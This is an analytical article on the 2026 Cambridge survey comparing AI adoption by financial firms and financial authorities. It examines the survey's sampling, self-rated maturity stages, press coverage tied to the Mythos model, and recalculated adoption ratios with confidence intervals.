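# The 2026 Cambridge survey of AI adoption by financial firms and their regulators

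## What the survey found and why it drew attention

Financial firms have gone further in using artificial intelligence (AI) than the public bodies that oversee them, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026). The centre, a research group at the University of Cambridge's Judge Business School, found that 40% of the financial firms it surveyed reported advanced adoption of AI, compared with 20% of the financial authorities. Respondents rated their own organisations on a five-stage scale, and "advanced" covers the top two stages, "scaling" and "transforming", where AI has moved past trials. The survey covered 203 fintechs (companies built around digital technology), 149 traditional financial institutions such as banks and insurers, and 130 authorities.

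The centre published the result on 28 April 2026, when banks and authorities were already worried about a new AI model that could find vulnerabilities in software. Journalists read the result as a warning about supervision. How far it supports that reading depends on what authorities do and how much of their work requires AI of their own.

### What financial authorities do

A financial authority is a central bank, regulator or supervisor that oversees financial firms; the centre calls all of them regulators. A company that wants to take deposits needs a licence before it opens for business. Before granting one, the authority looks into who owns the company, who will run it, how it plans to make money and how it will control its risks. The authority also carries out "fit and proper" checks, which test whether owners and managers are honest and competent enough for the job.

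A licensed firm sends the authority regular returns, which are standardised reports on matters such as its loans, its capital and the cash it can raise at short notice. Supervisors read these alongside news stories, internal bank files and notes from earlier reviews, and they inspect firms on site. If they find a breach, they can order changes, impose fines or, in serious cases, withdraw the licence.

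Some authorities, above all central banks, also monitor the stability of the whole financial system, because firms that look sound individually can still get into trouble together. In the speech *Agents of change*, Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, gave the example of a faulty 2024 software update from the security company CrowdStrike, which caused operational disruption. Breeden argued that authorities should treat simultaneous disruption at many firms as more likely than they have in the past, and should improve their tools for testing its effects in advance.

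Rule-makers decide what firms must do, while supervisors check whether a particular firm is doing it and press for change if it is not. The same organisation often does both. Solicitors Journal's *Governing AI across the financial services sector* gives British examples of each. An example of rule-making is the Bank of England's 2023 principles on how banks should manage the risks of the models they rely on, including AI models. An example of supervision is the later decision by the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank that oversees banks and insurers, to put AI on the list of subjects to raise with firms in 2026.

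An authority can write sensible rules about AI without using any AI itself. It is harder to say whether it can check a bank's compliance equally well without AI, and most of the argument over the Cambridge result is about that question.

### The Cambridge centre and its partners

The centre studies newer forms of finance. Its earlier subjects include fintech companies and open banking, in which customers let other companies use their bank data. It had also studied the technology that authorities themselves use. Arner (2026), a presentation by a member of the survey's research team, lists a December 2025 report from the centre on how authorities are digitalising supervision. The 2025 data for that report came from 148 authorities in 105 countries.

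Seven international bodies joined the AI survey as partners:

- the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks
- the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which monitors economies and lends to governments in difficulty
- the World Bank, which finances development
- the World Economic Forum, best known for its annual meeting in Davos
- the Inter-American Development Bank, which lends in Latin America and the Caribbean
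- CGAP, a partnership that works on poor people's access to finance
- the Arab Monetary Fund, a regional institution of Arab states

The UK's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office supported the work, and an organisation called Financial Innovation for Impact collaborated on it. Bryan Zhang, the centre's executive director, also chairs that organisation.

The partners advised on method, helped distribute the questionnaires and contributed to the published report, in several cases with signed commentaries. They had no access to the raw data, so the 40% and 20% figures are the centre's, and neither the IMF nor the Bank for International Settlements has separately vouched for them.

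The centre also had a practical purpose. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Global survey explores AI's future in financial services* (2025), published when the surveys launched, described them as central to a "global needs analysis study" and set out plans to teach authorities practical AI skills, including the use of agentic tools. The centre's intention to offer some of the training is relevant to its recommendation that authorities use more AI, but it is no reason to doubt the counts.

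In 2020 the centre and the World Economic Forum published *Transforming Paradigms*, a survey of AI among fintechs and traditional financial institutions. The 2026 survey added authorities and the vendors that sell AI to the industry. The share of fintechs that were at least piloting AI rose from 76.6% in 2020 to 87% in the new survey, although the centre cautions that both the technology and the questions changed. There is no earlier figure for authorities, so the two surveys cannot show whether the adoption gap between them and firms has grown or shrunk since 2020. The centre expects the gap between firms' deployment and supervisors' capacity to keep widening, and it may be right. Miguel Segoviano of the IMF, in a commentary that the centre printed with the results, named the limited time dimension of the data as a key outstanding issue.

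### The kinds of AI in the survey

The centre used the definition of AI from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The OECD defines AI as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. That covers technology ranging from a decades-old technique for scoring loans to software that acts on its own, so the centre also asked about particular kinds of AI.

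Classical machine learning covers programs that learn statistical patterns from past data. A lender can feed such a program thousands of old loan applications and a record of which borrowers repaid. The program adjusts its internal settings until it reliably reproduces those outcomes, and the lender then uses it to score new applicants. The centre counts even complex programs, such as neural networks with many layers, as classical.

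A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that a developer trains on a vast amount of text, code or other data, and that many organisations then adapt. Training one from scratch takes so much computing power that only a few specialised companies do it. A bank building an assistant to answer customers' questions will normally base it on a model from a company such as OpenAI or Google.

Generative AI produces content such as text, code or images, usually using a foundation model. A supervisor might use it to draft a summary of a long inspection file. The centre suggests that generative AI spread quickly because organisations can buy it ready-made and need little or no AI engineering of their own, whereas classical machine learning usually requires them to build and maintain a system.

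Agentic AI pursues a goal with limited human direction. It splits the goal into smaller tasks, chooses tools such as databases or other programs, checks the results and changes its approach if necessary. An agent that pays a household's bills, for instance, could compare balances, move money between accounts and make the payments without asking each time. The Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports several pilots of agentic payments among the applications to testing schemes at the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which oversees the conduct of British financial firms.

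The figures of 40% and 20% are based on a single rating for AI as a whole. The rating measures how widely AI has spread through an organisation and is a poor guide to how advanced the technology is. An authority could call itself "scaling" if it makes wide use of a long-established model for spotting suspicious transactions, or if it uses AI agents across several departments.

### Mythos and the press coverage

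The American company Anthropic disclosed its AI model Mythos about three weeks before the survey appeared. Mythos wrote and analysed code so well that experts thought its ability to find security weaknesses might be unprecedented. Banks had particular reason to worry because many still run on old software, where flaws can go unnoticed for years and are slow to fix.

Anthropic did not offer the model to the public. Starling Insights' *Banks Scramble to Access Mythos AI* (2026) reported that only the partners in an Anthropic initiative called Project Glasswing and around 40 other organisations had access, and that JPMorgan was the only bank Anthropic had publicly confirmed. Other banks wanted to test the model too. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, said in mid-April that Anthropic may have found a way to "crack the whole cyber risk world open" (quoted by GARP, an association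 of risk managers, 2026). The chief executive of Barclays called the model a serious threat to the global banking system.

However, Gulf Times' *Banking industry scrambles for Anthropic's Mythos as global regulators review risks* reports that three supervisory sources in Europe told Reuters that supervisors there were not yet overly concerned and were assessing the model through their existing cyber resilience procedures. A banking source said that the European Central Bank and other authorities had asked banks whether they knew of the threat and could respond to it. This is ordinary supervision, and authorities can question firms and judge their answers without using AI.

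The survey came out in the middle of this. Reuters opened its story, *Global regulators trail banks in AI as Mythos raises oversight concerns*, by saying that the result had called into question authorities' ability to monitor and combat the risks of models such as Mythos. It paired the low level of advanced adoption with the finding that only 24% of authorities collect data on AI adoption in the industry. It also reported the centre's argument that authorities need agentic AI of their own. Other outlets, including Global News in Canada, carried the story.

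The centre's researchers wrote about Mythos in their report, and the business school mentioned it in its announcement, Cambridge Judge Business School's *Report finds uneven AI adoption in financial services* (2026), so journalists did not invent the link. But respondents filled in the questionnaires between October 2025 and January 2026, months before Anthropic disclosed Mythos, so they were not rating their readiness for that model. The survey describes the general state of AI in authorities shortly before this specific threat arrived, which makes it weaker evidence about the threat than the Reuters opening suggests.

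In its headline, Reuters described authorities as trailing "banks", but fintechs made up more than half of the firms in the survey, and traditional financial institutions include insurers and asset managers as well as banks. Reuters also wrote that firms were adopting AI at "more than twice the rate" of their supervisors, which many readers will take as a statement about speed. The centre measured how many organisations had reached a given stage at one point in time, which doesn't show how fast either group was moving.

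Other outlets focused on different points. National Technology News' *AI adoption by financial regulators lagging, report finds* led with the gap in AI adoption between firms and regulators. Computer Weekly's *Global study reveals biggest risks of AI in finance sector* began with data privacy and hallucinations, the false outputs AI models sometimes produce. It also cited a January 2026 report in which a committee of British MPs accused the Bank of England and the FCA of a "wait-and-see approach" to AI.

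At the launch event, Harish Natarajan, a practice manager at the World Bank, said that authorities in emerging economies often lack the data and skills they need to embed AI, Reuters reported. Zhang made a broader claim in the business school's announcement, saying that AI risks such as cyber vulnerabilities were "compounding faster than they can be humanly overseen". That claim is much harder to test with a survey than Natarajan's.

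### Three matters behind one headline

Much of the coverage does not distinguish between an authority's own use of AI, its knowledge of how firms use AI, and the rules it sets for them. The comparison of 40% with 20% concerns only authorities' own use, while the 24% figure concerns their knowledge of firms' use. The MPs' complaint was about how authorities manage the risks of AI in the industry, including their choice to rely on existing rules, and had little to do with how much AI their staff use. The centre's questionnaire for authorities separated use from knowledge, with one part on AI inside the institution and another on AI in the market.

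The FCA has taken different approaches to using AI itself, monitoring firms' use of it and writing rules for it. At a parliamentary hearing on 13 October 2026, Jessica Rusu, its chief data, information and intelligence officer, cited the cost of financial crime, roughly £15 billion a year in the UK, as a reason to invest in the FCA's own AI. Nikhil Rathi, its chief executive, told the same hearing that the FCA was not asking for new powers over AI, at least for now. Two weeks later the FCA and the Bank of England published their fourth survey of AI in British finance, in which 86% of the 196 respondents reported using it. The Legal 500 describes both officials' statements and the survey. To survey firms, the FCA needed a questionnaire and enough standing to expect replies. Solicitors Journal explains that the FCA decided not to write AI-specific rules because it judged its existing ones sufficient.

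An authority could run excellent AI tools against money laundering and still not know which models its banks use to approve loans. Officials who have built and tested a model are probably better at questioning a bank about its own, so an authority's use of AI may well be connected to how well it supervises AI in banks. But the adoption gap alone doesn't establish this, and showing it would require evidence of how supervision works in practice.

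## How the survey was run and who answered

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance wrote three online questionnaires, one each for financial firms, financial authorities and AI vendors. It collected answers between October 2025 and January 2026 in ten languages (English, Spanish, Portuguese, French, Arabic, simplified Chinese, Tagalog, Thai, Ukrainian and Vietnamese). It found respondents through its partners' networks, direct approaches and LinkedIn.

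Organisations chose whether to take part. In its public invitation, *Survey on the intersect of fintech, banks, regulators and AI vendors*, the centre offered to name participants in the published report, invite them to events with their peers and let them compare themselves with similar organisations. It also promised to keep individual answers confidential. The open invitation had no fixed list of invitees, so nobody can calculate a response rate. National surveys such as the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) cover a better-defined population, because an authority knows which firms it has licensed.

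The centre then removed duplicate and incomplete responses, used software to flag bots, and looked for inconsistent or implausible entries, such as a country in the wrong region or an improbable figure for revenue or AI spending. It does not say how many responses it discarded. Some of the remaining respondents had skipped questions, and only 234 of the 352 firms gave their annual AI spending. But all 352 firms and all 130 authorities rated their overall use of AI, so skipped questions do not affect the headline comparison.

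The centre turned the ratings into percentages by dividing the number of organisations at each stage by the number of respondents. Every organisation counts once, so a bank with 50,000 employees has the same weight as a start-up with ten, and the European Central Bank (ECB) has the same weight as the financial regulator of the Turks and Caicos Islands.

### The sample

The centre surveyed 203 fintechs, 149 traditional financial institutions, 130 authorities and 146 AI vendors, a total of 628 respondents. The comparison of 40% with 20% excludes the vendors. Fintechs make up 58% of the financial firms, close to their share in the centre's previous survey. That survey, reported by Ryll, Barton and colleagues in *A Global AI in Financial Services Survey*, had 151 respondents from 33 countries, 54% of them fintechs.

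Cambridge Judge Business School announced that the survey's respondents came from "across 151 jurisdictions". This figure includes every country where any respondent operates, so one multinational bank or software company can add many countries by itself. Respondents have their headquarters in 124 countries. The 130 authorities cover fewer still, since most of them work in a single country, and those the centre named come from roughly 90 countries and territories. Global News' *Regulators lag banks in AI as Anthropic’s Mythos raises oversight concerns* (2026) mentioned the 151 countries directly after the 130 authorities, as if the authorities alone covered that many.

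The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance gives this regional breakdown:

| Region | Firms operating there | Authorities |
|---|---|---|
| Asia-Pacific | 125 | 16 |
| Europe | 115 | 35 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 101 | 32 |
| Middle East and North Africa | 56 | 25 |
| North America | 56 | 2 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 50 | 20 |

The regional counts of firms add up to more than 352 because many firms operate in several regions. More than a third of the firms operate in Asia-Pacific, but only 12% of the authorities are based there, and 56 operate in North America, where only two authorities are based. The survey therefore compares firms with authorities that, in many cases, do not oversee them. The centre warns that differences in the three samples' geographical spread limit some comparisons between them.

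Some of this pattern probably reflects the centre's contacts. Two regions, the Middle East and North Africa, and Latin America and the Caribbean, each have a regional institution among the survey's partners, and together they supplied 57 of the 130 authorities. The centre also thanks staff at four institutions that took part in the survey for helping with distribution or data collection: the Bank of England, the FCA, the Central Bank of the United Arab Emirates and the Dubai Financial Services Authority.

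Firms and authorities are much better matched by national income. Emerging economies account for 58% of the firms and 61% of the authorities. The centre used the World Bank's income categories and classed every high-income country as "advanced", which puts Guyana and Seychelles in the same group as Britain. The sample has 203 firms in emerging economies and 149 in advanced ones. By coincidence, these are also the numbers of fintechs and traditional financial institutions, though the groups are different.

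### The five maturity stages

The five stages are "very limited or not at all", "exploring", "piloting", "scaling" and "transforming". Nobody outside an organisation checked its rating. According to the centre, the respondents were senior managers, technology leads and officials with direct knowledge of their organisation's AI strategy. The centre asks readers to treat the ratings as perceptions rather than objective measurements.

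The stages have a clear order, but it is unclear where one ends and the next begins. The centre's glossary lists all but the lowest of the five and defines none of them. The labels also mix two measures, since "piloting" describes how far a project has got and "very limited" describes how much AI an organisation uses. Suppose one department of a central bank uses a finished AI tool every day, and the other departments have no AI. One official might reasonably choose "scaling" because the tool is past its trial, while a colleague might just as reasonably choose "very limited" because the other departments have none.

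The centre describes the top stage differently for firms and authorities. In a summary of the results, *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report*, Garvey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe the 14% of firms in that stage as seeing AI as transformational to their strategy and competitive advantage. A central bank has no competitors in that sense. In a passage on Latin American authorities, the full report instead describes "transforming" as the level at which AI becomes a key building block of supervision and regulation. An authority could meet that description without coming close to meeting the one for firms.

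This matters less because only two authorities chose "transforming". Nearly all the authorities with advanced adoption rated themselves as "scaling", and the centre's report has no comparable description of that stage. The closest it comes is a chart on agentic AI that groups "scaling" and "transforming" together as "deployed", which suggests that the centre had working systems in mind. Respondents may have seen fuller wording on screen, but the report doesn't reproduce any, so readers can't tell whether a bank and a central bank meant the same thing by "scaling". The ratings show that firms were more likely than authorities to describe themselves as past the trial stage, but they are weak evidence that firms use twice as much AI.

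### Which authorities took part

The centre named the authorities that took part but did not say how each answered. For firms, it printed only a selection of logos, so outsiders can check the mix of authorities far more closely than the mix of firms.

The 130 authorities include the Bank of England, the FCA, the ECB, the Hong Kong Monetary Authority, and the central banks of Brazil, Italy, Saudi Arabia and South Africa. Sixty described themselves as central banks. Some are outside mainstream financial supervision, including ten data or information regulators, four government ministries and a competition regulator.

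No US federal agency is on the list. The Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which share the supervision of American banks, are all missing. The entry "Securities and Exchange Commission" is almost certainly Ghana's regulator rather than the American one of the same name, because the list is alphabetical by country and the entry falls between Ghana's data protection commission and the Bank of Greece. The centre counts two authorities in North America, both Canadian, and neither supervises Canada's banks. They are the Ontario Securities Commission, which regulates securities markets in one province, and the Canadian Investment Regulatory Organization, which oversees investment dealers.

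There are also no national authorities from mainland China, Japan, Singapore, Germany or France. The only Indian authority is the International Financial Services Centres Authority, which regulates special zones for international finance. The Reserve Bank of India, which supervises the country's banks, is absent. Australia's only entry is its competition regulator. The ECB partly makes up for the absence of German and French authorities, because it directly supervises the largest banks in the euro area. The Hong Kong Monetary Authority doesn't do the same for mainland China, because it oversees a separate financial system.

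Of the world's seven largest economies, only Britain had its main national authorities in the survey. The survey therefore leaves out the authorities responsible for much of the world's finance, a serious gap for a study with "global" in its title. Its geographical spread is global, however. When the survey launched, its research lead, Kieran Garvey, told Cambridge Judge Business School that including low- and middle-income countries would give "a more representative, global view". The centre did well on that measure, with 79 authorities from emerging economies, many of which rarely feature in research on financial technology.

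Their absence probably makes authorities look slightly less advanced than they are, because large authorities in rich countries tend to have more money and technical staff. But each authority counts once, so the effect on the headline figure can only be modest. Twenty-five of the 130 authorities reported advanced adoption. If ten of the missing authorities had answered and all had reported advanced adoption, the share would have risen from 19% to 25%.

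The list contains 128 entries for 130 respondents, and the Bank of Mongolia appears twice, so the centre may have counted two answers from one institution. Panama's securities regulator may also appear twice, but a few repeats would barely change the result.

### Likely biases

The centre accepts that institutions more engaged in AI may have been more likely to respond, leaving less mature firms underrepresented. An organisation that does nothing with AI has little reason to fill in a questionnaire about it. This would push up the adoption figures for both firms and authorities, but probably more for firms. The centre heard from a sizeable share of the world's few hundred financial authorities, whereas the 352 firms come from a population of many thousands, which leaves far more room for self-selection. If so, the true adoption gap between firms and authorities is narrower than the published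 one.

Self-rating skews the answers in the same direction, at least for firms. The centre notes that respondents were likely to be the people who championed AI in their organisations, and that firms with large AI investments may have strong incentives to report good results. The centre was discussing reported profits, but the same people also chose their firm's maturity stage. Officials' motives are harder to guess. An official who runs an innovation team may want to show progress, while another may prefer to stress how much remains to be done, especially as the centre had presented the survey as a way to identify training needs. There is therefore no good reason to assume that firms and officials exaggerate equally.

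The sample also contains many small firms. Of the 352 firms, 129 have 50 employees or fewer, 110 have between 51 and 500, and only 19 have more than 50,000. The centre warns that its totals may hide differences between firms of different sizes, particularly for the largest and most systemically important institutions. Its usual size split does little to solve this, because it puts a payments company with 60 staff in the same category as a multinational bank.

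The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance found advanced adoption at 44 of the 129 smallest firms (34%) and 97 of the 223 larger ones (43%), so the large number of small firms lowers the overall figure slightly. The large number of fintechs raises it, because they reported advanced adoption more often than traditional financial institutions did. Many fintechs are also small, so the two effects can't be separated without the individual answers.

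The centre used the same wording for firms and authorities where it could and tailored other questions to each group. The clearest example is the list of tasks for which respondents might use AI. Firms reported on 28 tasks, including software development, data visualisation and human resources, and their most common uses were in the back office. The main breakdown for authorities also has 28 tasks, but these are regulatory, such as detecting market misconduct or screening licence applications. An authority whose programmers all use an AI coding assistant could not record that there. Comparing the two sets of tasks would therefore make authorities look less active than they are. The overall maturity rating largely avoids this problem because respondents were judging their organisation as a whole.

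## How large the adoption gap is

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance published the number of organisations at each maturity stage, so anyone can rebuild the 40% and 20% and try other comparisons:

| Stage | Fintechs | Traditional financial institutions | All firms | Authorities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very limited or not at all | 2 | 7 | 9 | 10 |
| Exploring | 24 | 32 | 56 | 52 |
| Piloting | 81 | 65 | 146 | 43 |
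| Scaling | 57 | 36 | 93 | 23 |
| Transforming | 39 | 9 | 48 | 2 |
| Total | 203 | 149 | 352 | 130 |

Advanced adoption, the sum of the scaling and transforming rows, covers 141 of 352 firms (40.1%) and 25 of 130 authorities (19.2%). The centre's figure of 20% for authorities is slightly high, apparently because it rounded the shares for scaling (17.7% to 18%) and transforming (1.5% to 2%) before adding them. Based on the exact shares, advanced adoption is 2.1 times as common among firms as among authorities, and the adoption gap is 21 percentage points.

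The most common answer among firms was "piloting", which 41% chose. Among authorities, the most common answer was "exploring", which 40% chose, compared with 16% of firms. Few firms or authorities put themselves at the bottom of the scale.

### How much of the ratio could be chance

Only 25 authorities reported advanced adoption, so a few different answers would have changed the ratio noticeably. A 95% confidence interval gives a rough idea of this uncertainty. If researchers repeatedly drew random samples and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true ratio.

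A ratio can't fall below zero but can rise without limit, which makes its uncertainty lopsided. The usual method therefore works with the natural logarithm of the ratio, where the uncertainty is roughly symmetrical, and converts back at the end:

1. The ratio is 0.4006 ÷ 0.1923 = 2.08, and its natural logarithm is 0.734.
2. The standard error, which measures the typical size of chance variation, is √(1/141 − 1/352 + 1/25 − 1/130) = 0.191.
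3. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so it runs from 0.734 − 0.375 to 0.734 + 0.375, or 0.359 to 1.109.
4. Converting back from logarithms gives a ratio between 1.4 and 3.0.

Most of the uncertainty comes from the term 1/25, the small number of advanced authorities. Surveying another thousand firms would barely narrow the interval.

The interval covers only chance variation. It assumes random samples, but these organisations volunteered and rated themselves, and no formula corrects for that. The gap would disappear if about 73 of the 141 advanced firms had overstated their stage and no authority had. Some firms probably did overstate it, but it would be surprising if more than half had.

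### Type of firm and type of country

The next table shows the same calculation for different groups. The first four rows compare firms with all 130 authorities, and the last two compare firms with authorities from the same group of countries.

| Firms compared | Firms with advanced adoption | Authorities with advanced adoption | Ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All firms | 141 of 352 (40%) | 25 of 130 (19%) | 2.1 | 1.4 to 3.0 |
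| Fintechs | 96 of 203 (47%) | 25 of 130 (19%) | 2.5 | 1.7 to 3.6 |
| Traditional financial institutions | 45 of 149 (30%) | 25 of 130 (19%) | 1.6 | 1.02 to 2.4 |
| Firms with more than 50 employees | 97 of 223 (43%) | 25 of 130 (19%) | 2.3 | 1.5 to 3.3 |
| Firms in advanced economies | 76 of 149 (51%) | 17 of 51 (33%) | 1.5 | 1.01 to 2.3 |
| Firms in emerging economies | 65 of 203 (32%) | 8 of 79 (10%) | 3.2 | 1.6 to 6.3 |

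The Reuters and Global News headlines refer to banks, but the centre published no separate adoption figure for them. The closest figure is for traditional financial institutions, whose share is only 1.6 times the authorities' share. The interval for that ratio barely excludes 1, the value at which the two groups would be equal, and would have included it if one more authority had rated itself "scaling". It would also take much less exaggeration to close this gap, since about 16 overstated ratings among the 45 advanced institutions would be enough. "Regulators lag the industry" is a sound summary of the survey. They may well lag banks too, but the evidence for that is much weaker.

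A fairer comparison might lower the ratio further. The centre suggests that its emerging-economy sample may contain a higher proportion of fintechs. If so, traditional institutions are more likely than firms overall to be in advanced economies, and they should be compared with a group of authorities that has the same split. The centre doesn't give that split, but if half of the traditional institutions were in advanced economies, the matching authorities would have an advanced-adoption rate of 22%, and the ratio would fall to 1.4.

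AI adoption among authorities differs greatly by country income, which general statements about "regulators" hide. A third of authorities in advanced economies (33%) reported advanced adoption, compared with a tenth in emerging economies. The advanced-economy share is about the same as that of firms in emerging economies (32%) and slightly higher than that of the survey's traditional institutions (30%).

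The gap between firms and authorities is 22 percentage points in emerging economies and 18 in advanced ones. The ratio of the firms' share to the authorities' share is about twice as high in emerging economies (3.2, compared with 1.5), largely because the authorities' share there is so low. The emerging-economy ratio is also based on eight authorities, and the difference between the two ratios could be due to chance.

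Other evidence also suggests that authorities in richer countries are ahead, but the size of the gap is unclear. CGAP's *AI-Powered SupTech for Financial Inclusion* reports that 85% of authorities in advanced economies and 53% in emerging ones use AI-powered supervisory technology. Starling Insights' *Closing the Gap in AI-Powered SupTech* (2026), which summarises the same research brief, applies the 85% to supervisory technology in general, much of which contains no AI. If Starling Insights is right, CGAP's figures cover digital tools in general and can't be compared with the Cambridge figures.

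Although adoption varies greatly with country income, the different mix of countries among firms and authorities explains little of the headline gap. If the authorities had the same mix as the firms, with 42.3% in advanced economies and 57.7% in emerging ones, the share of authorities reporting advanced adoption would be 0.423 × 33.3% + 0.577 × 10.1% = 19.9%. That is less than one point above their actual share, and firms would still be twice as likely to report advanced adoption.

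This adjustment accounts for income but not region, which also matters. In a commentary printed with the results, staff of the Inter-American Development Bank reported that 3% of Latin American and Caribbean authorities had reached "scaling" and none had reached "transforming". The survey included 32 authorities from the region, so 3% is one authority. Among the other 98, advanced adoption is 24%. However, the region is not over-represented among the authorities, because it supplies 25% of them and 29% of the firms operate there. The mismatches are larger in Asia-Pacific and North America, but the centre gives no maturity ratings for those regions, so outsiders cannot adjust for them.

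### Where to draw the line

The centre's definition of advanced adoption is reasonable, but another sensible threshold is "piloting", the stage at which an organisation begins to try AI in practice. Of the 352 firms, 287 are at that stage or beyond (81.5%, which the centre reports as 81%), compared with 68 of the 130 authorities (52%).

Lowering the threshold to include piloting cuts the ratio from 2.1 to 1.6 but widens the gap from 21 percentage points to 29, so the same answers can make the difference look smaller or larger depending on which measure is quoted. At this threshold, 76% of authorities in advanced economies were at least piloting AI, compared with 74% of traditional financial institutions. In emerging economies, only 37% of authorities were doing so, compared with 76% of firms.

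A third approach compares stages without choosing a cutoff. If one firm and one authority were picked at random from the survey, the firm would be ahead 56% of the time, the two would be level 25% of the time, and the authority would be ahead 19% of the time. If the firm were a traditional institution, it would be ahead 48% of the time and the authority 24%. Firms tend to be further along, but the two groups overlap a lot, and the median firm and the median authority are both at the "piloting" stage.

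The ratio between firms and authorities is largest when only the "transforming" stage is counted. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance describes a "sevenfold gap" at this stage, 14% of firms against 2% of authorities. The 2% is two authorities, one in an advanced economy and one in an emerging economy. The unrounded shares give a ratio of 8.9, with an interval of 2.2 to 36 by the same method as before. If one of the two had chosen "scaling", the ratio would have been nearly 18, and if two more authorities had chosen "transforming", it would have been 4.4. The survey supports the claim that very few authorities see themselves at this stage, but two authorities are too few to support a specific multiple.

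The top stage, "transforming", also fits authorities poorly because the centre associates it with competitive advantage. An authority put off by this would probably have chosen "scaling", which still counts as advanced, so the combined figure is safer to use than the figure for either stage alone. More than half of the 21-point gap comes from "transforming" and the rest from "scaling", but that split deserves little weight.

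### Differences between kinds of AI

The centre also asked about particular kinds of AI. For these questions, it counts an organisation as an active adopter if it is at least piloting the technology, so the figures are comparable with the 81% and 52% above rather than the headline 40% and 20%.

| Kind of AI | Fintechs | Traditional financial institutions | All firms | Authorities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
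| Classical machine learning | 76% | 73% | 75% | 53% or 57% |
| Generative AI | 69% | 75% | 71% | 52% |
| Agentic AI | 57% | 45% | 52% | 28% |

The uncertain entry comes from an error in the centre's chart, which labels the authorities' bar for classical machine learning as 53%, or 74 authorities. For 74 to be 53%, about 140 authorities would have had to answer, but only 130 were in the survey. If the percentage is right, the count should be about 69. If the count is right, the share is at least 57%, which is still well below the firms' share.

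Traditional institutions were more likely than fintechs to be piloting or using generative AI, which reverses the usual order. Authorities therefore look further behind when compared with traditional institutions (52% against 75%) than when compared with fintechs. The 75% figure is the survey's best support for the headlines about banks, although it includes trials as well as working systems.

Some authorities use generative AI without counting it as a pilot. When the centre asked which companies' foundation models respondents used, 31 of the 130 authorities (24%) said they used none, compared with 5% of firms and 9% of traditional institutions. The other 99 authorities used at least one, but only 67 said they were piloting generative AI or had gone further. The remaining 32 or so presumably have staff trying out a chatbot or similar tool, and regard this as exploring.

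The gap was proportionally widest for agentic AI, which firms were almost twice as likely as authorities to be at least piloting. Over half of these firms were at the pilot stage. About 23% of all firms had reached the scaling or transforming stages with agents, with fintechs (25%) barely ahead of traditional institutions (23%). Firms in emerging economies were slightly more likely than those in advanced economies to be piloting or using agents (55% against 51%), the reverse of the pattern for AI overall. The centre thinks the number of fintechs in its emerging-economy sample may explain this.

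In a separate question that gives a stricter measure, the centre asked respondents which kinds of AI had already been achieved and which they expected by 2030. For classical machine learning, 48% of firms and 37% of authorities answered "achieved today", compared with 56% and 28% for generative AI, and 30% and 9% for agentic AI. The ratio of the firms' share to the authorities' share therefore rises from 1.3 to 2.0 to 3.3 as the technology gets newer. This fits the idea that authorities are closest to firms in older techniques and furthest behind in agents. But it is unclear whether respondents were describing their own organisation or the whole financial sector. In answer to the same question, 26 firms said that artificial general intelligence, which the centre defined as AI that matches people on all tasks, had been achieved, so at least some respondents were not describing systems in use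 at their own firm.

Fernández, Charnay and colleagues report a much larger gap in their work for S&P Global, a company that provides credit ratings and financial data. They report that 30% of financial institutions had fully deployed generative AI, while only 2% of authorities had reached "sustained deployment with continuous improvement", a ratio of 15 at face value. The authorities' figure comes from the December 2025 study of 148 authorities, and the firms' figure comes from a separate survey. The thresholds also differ, because only authorities had to show continuous improvement to reach the top category.

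The lower answers on the two scales are easier to compare. A further 43% of financial institutions were using generative AI in specific teams or workflows, and a further 16% of authorities had deployed it to a limited extent. In total, 73% of firms and 18% of authorities had some deployment, a ratio of about four to one, which is still a wider gap than the Cambridge survey found. Another 16% of authorities were running pilots, so 34% were at least piloting generative AI, compared with 52% in the Cambridge survey. The Cambridge survey's later dates, different mix of authorities and different questions could all have contributed to the difference. Fernández and colleagues also found only a handful of authorities testing AI agents, and they describe the Cambridge figure of 28% as somewhat higher than their own evidence.

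The gap has the same direction in all these comparisons, but its size depends heavily on the question asked. A ratio of about two fairly describes the gap in organisations' overall self-ratings in the Cambridge survey, but it is a poor guide to the gap for any particular technology.

### Adoption levels and adoption speed

The Reuters phrase "more than twice the rate" is accurate for the shares of firms and authorities that had adopted AI at one date, but the survey didn't measure how fast either group was adopting it. Firms could be far ahead because they started earlier, even if authorities are now adopting AI faster. Measuring speed requires asking the same question at least twice, as the Bank of England and the FCA have done for British firms. The share of those firms that reported using AI rose from 58% in 2022 to 75% in 2024 and 86% in 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons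 From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026).

The centre treats the 24-point gap in agentic AI as a possible sign that the industry is moving faster than authorities are adopting tools to oversee agents. It also describes fintechs as "moving faster" than traditional institutions, but it gives an earlier figure, from 2020, only for fintechs.

Some evidence suggests that authorities have recently been adopting AI quickly. *Supervisors report sharp increase in AI adoption* (2026), part of the trade publication Central Banking's yearly comparison of supervisory authorities, reports that the share using AI for supervision rose from 24.2% in 2025 to "more than 75%" in 2026. The second figure should be 74%, because 25.7% of the 35 institutions reported no use. The 2025 round had 33 institutions, according to Central Banking's *Supervisors widely use suptech tools for data collection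 and validation*, so the number using AI rose from about eight to 26. That rise is too large to be due to chance, but with groups this small, a change in which institutions took part could explain some of it. The threshold is also low, because an authority counts if it uses AI for any supervisory task, and the most common one was summarising documents.

If the true rise was anything like that large, the share of authorities using AI at all grew faster that year than the share of British firms using it. Most firms already used AI, so their share had less room to grow. These figures do not show that authorities are catching up in advanced adoption, which takes longer and which Central Banking did not measure.

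For new technologies, a single survey gives some information about the speed of adoption, because everyone started at about the same time. Few organisations were using generative AI before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. About three years later, 71% of firms and 52% of authorities were at least piloting generative AI. The share rose by an average of roughly 24 percentage points a year among firms and 17 among authorities, so firms moved about 1.4 times as fast over that period. A second round of the survey would be needed to show whether firms were still moving faster at the time of the first.

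## What financial authorities use AI for

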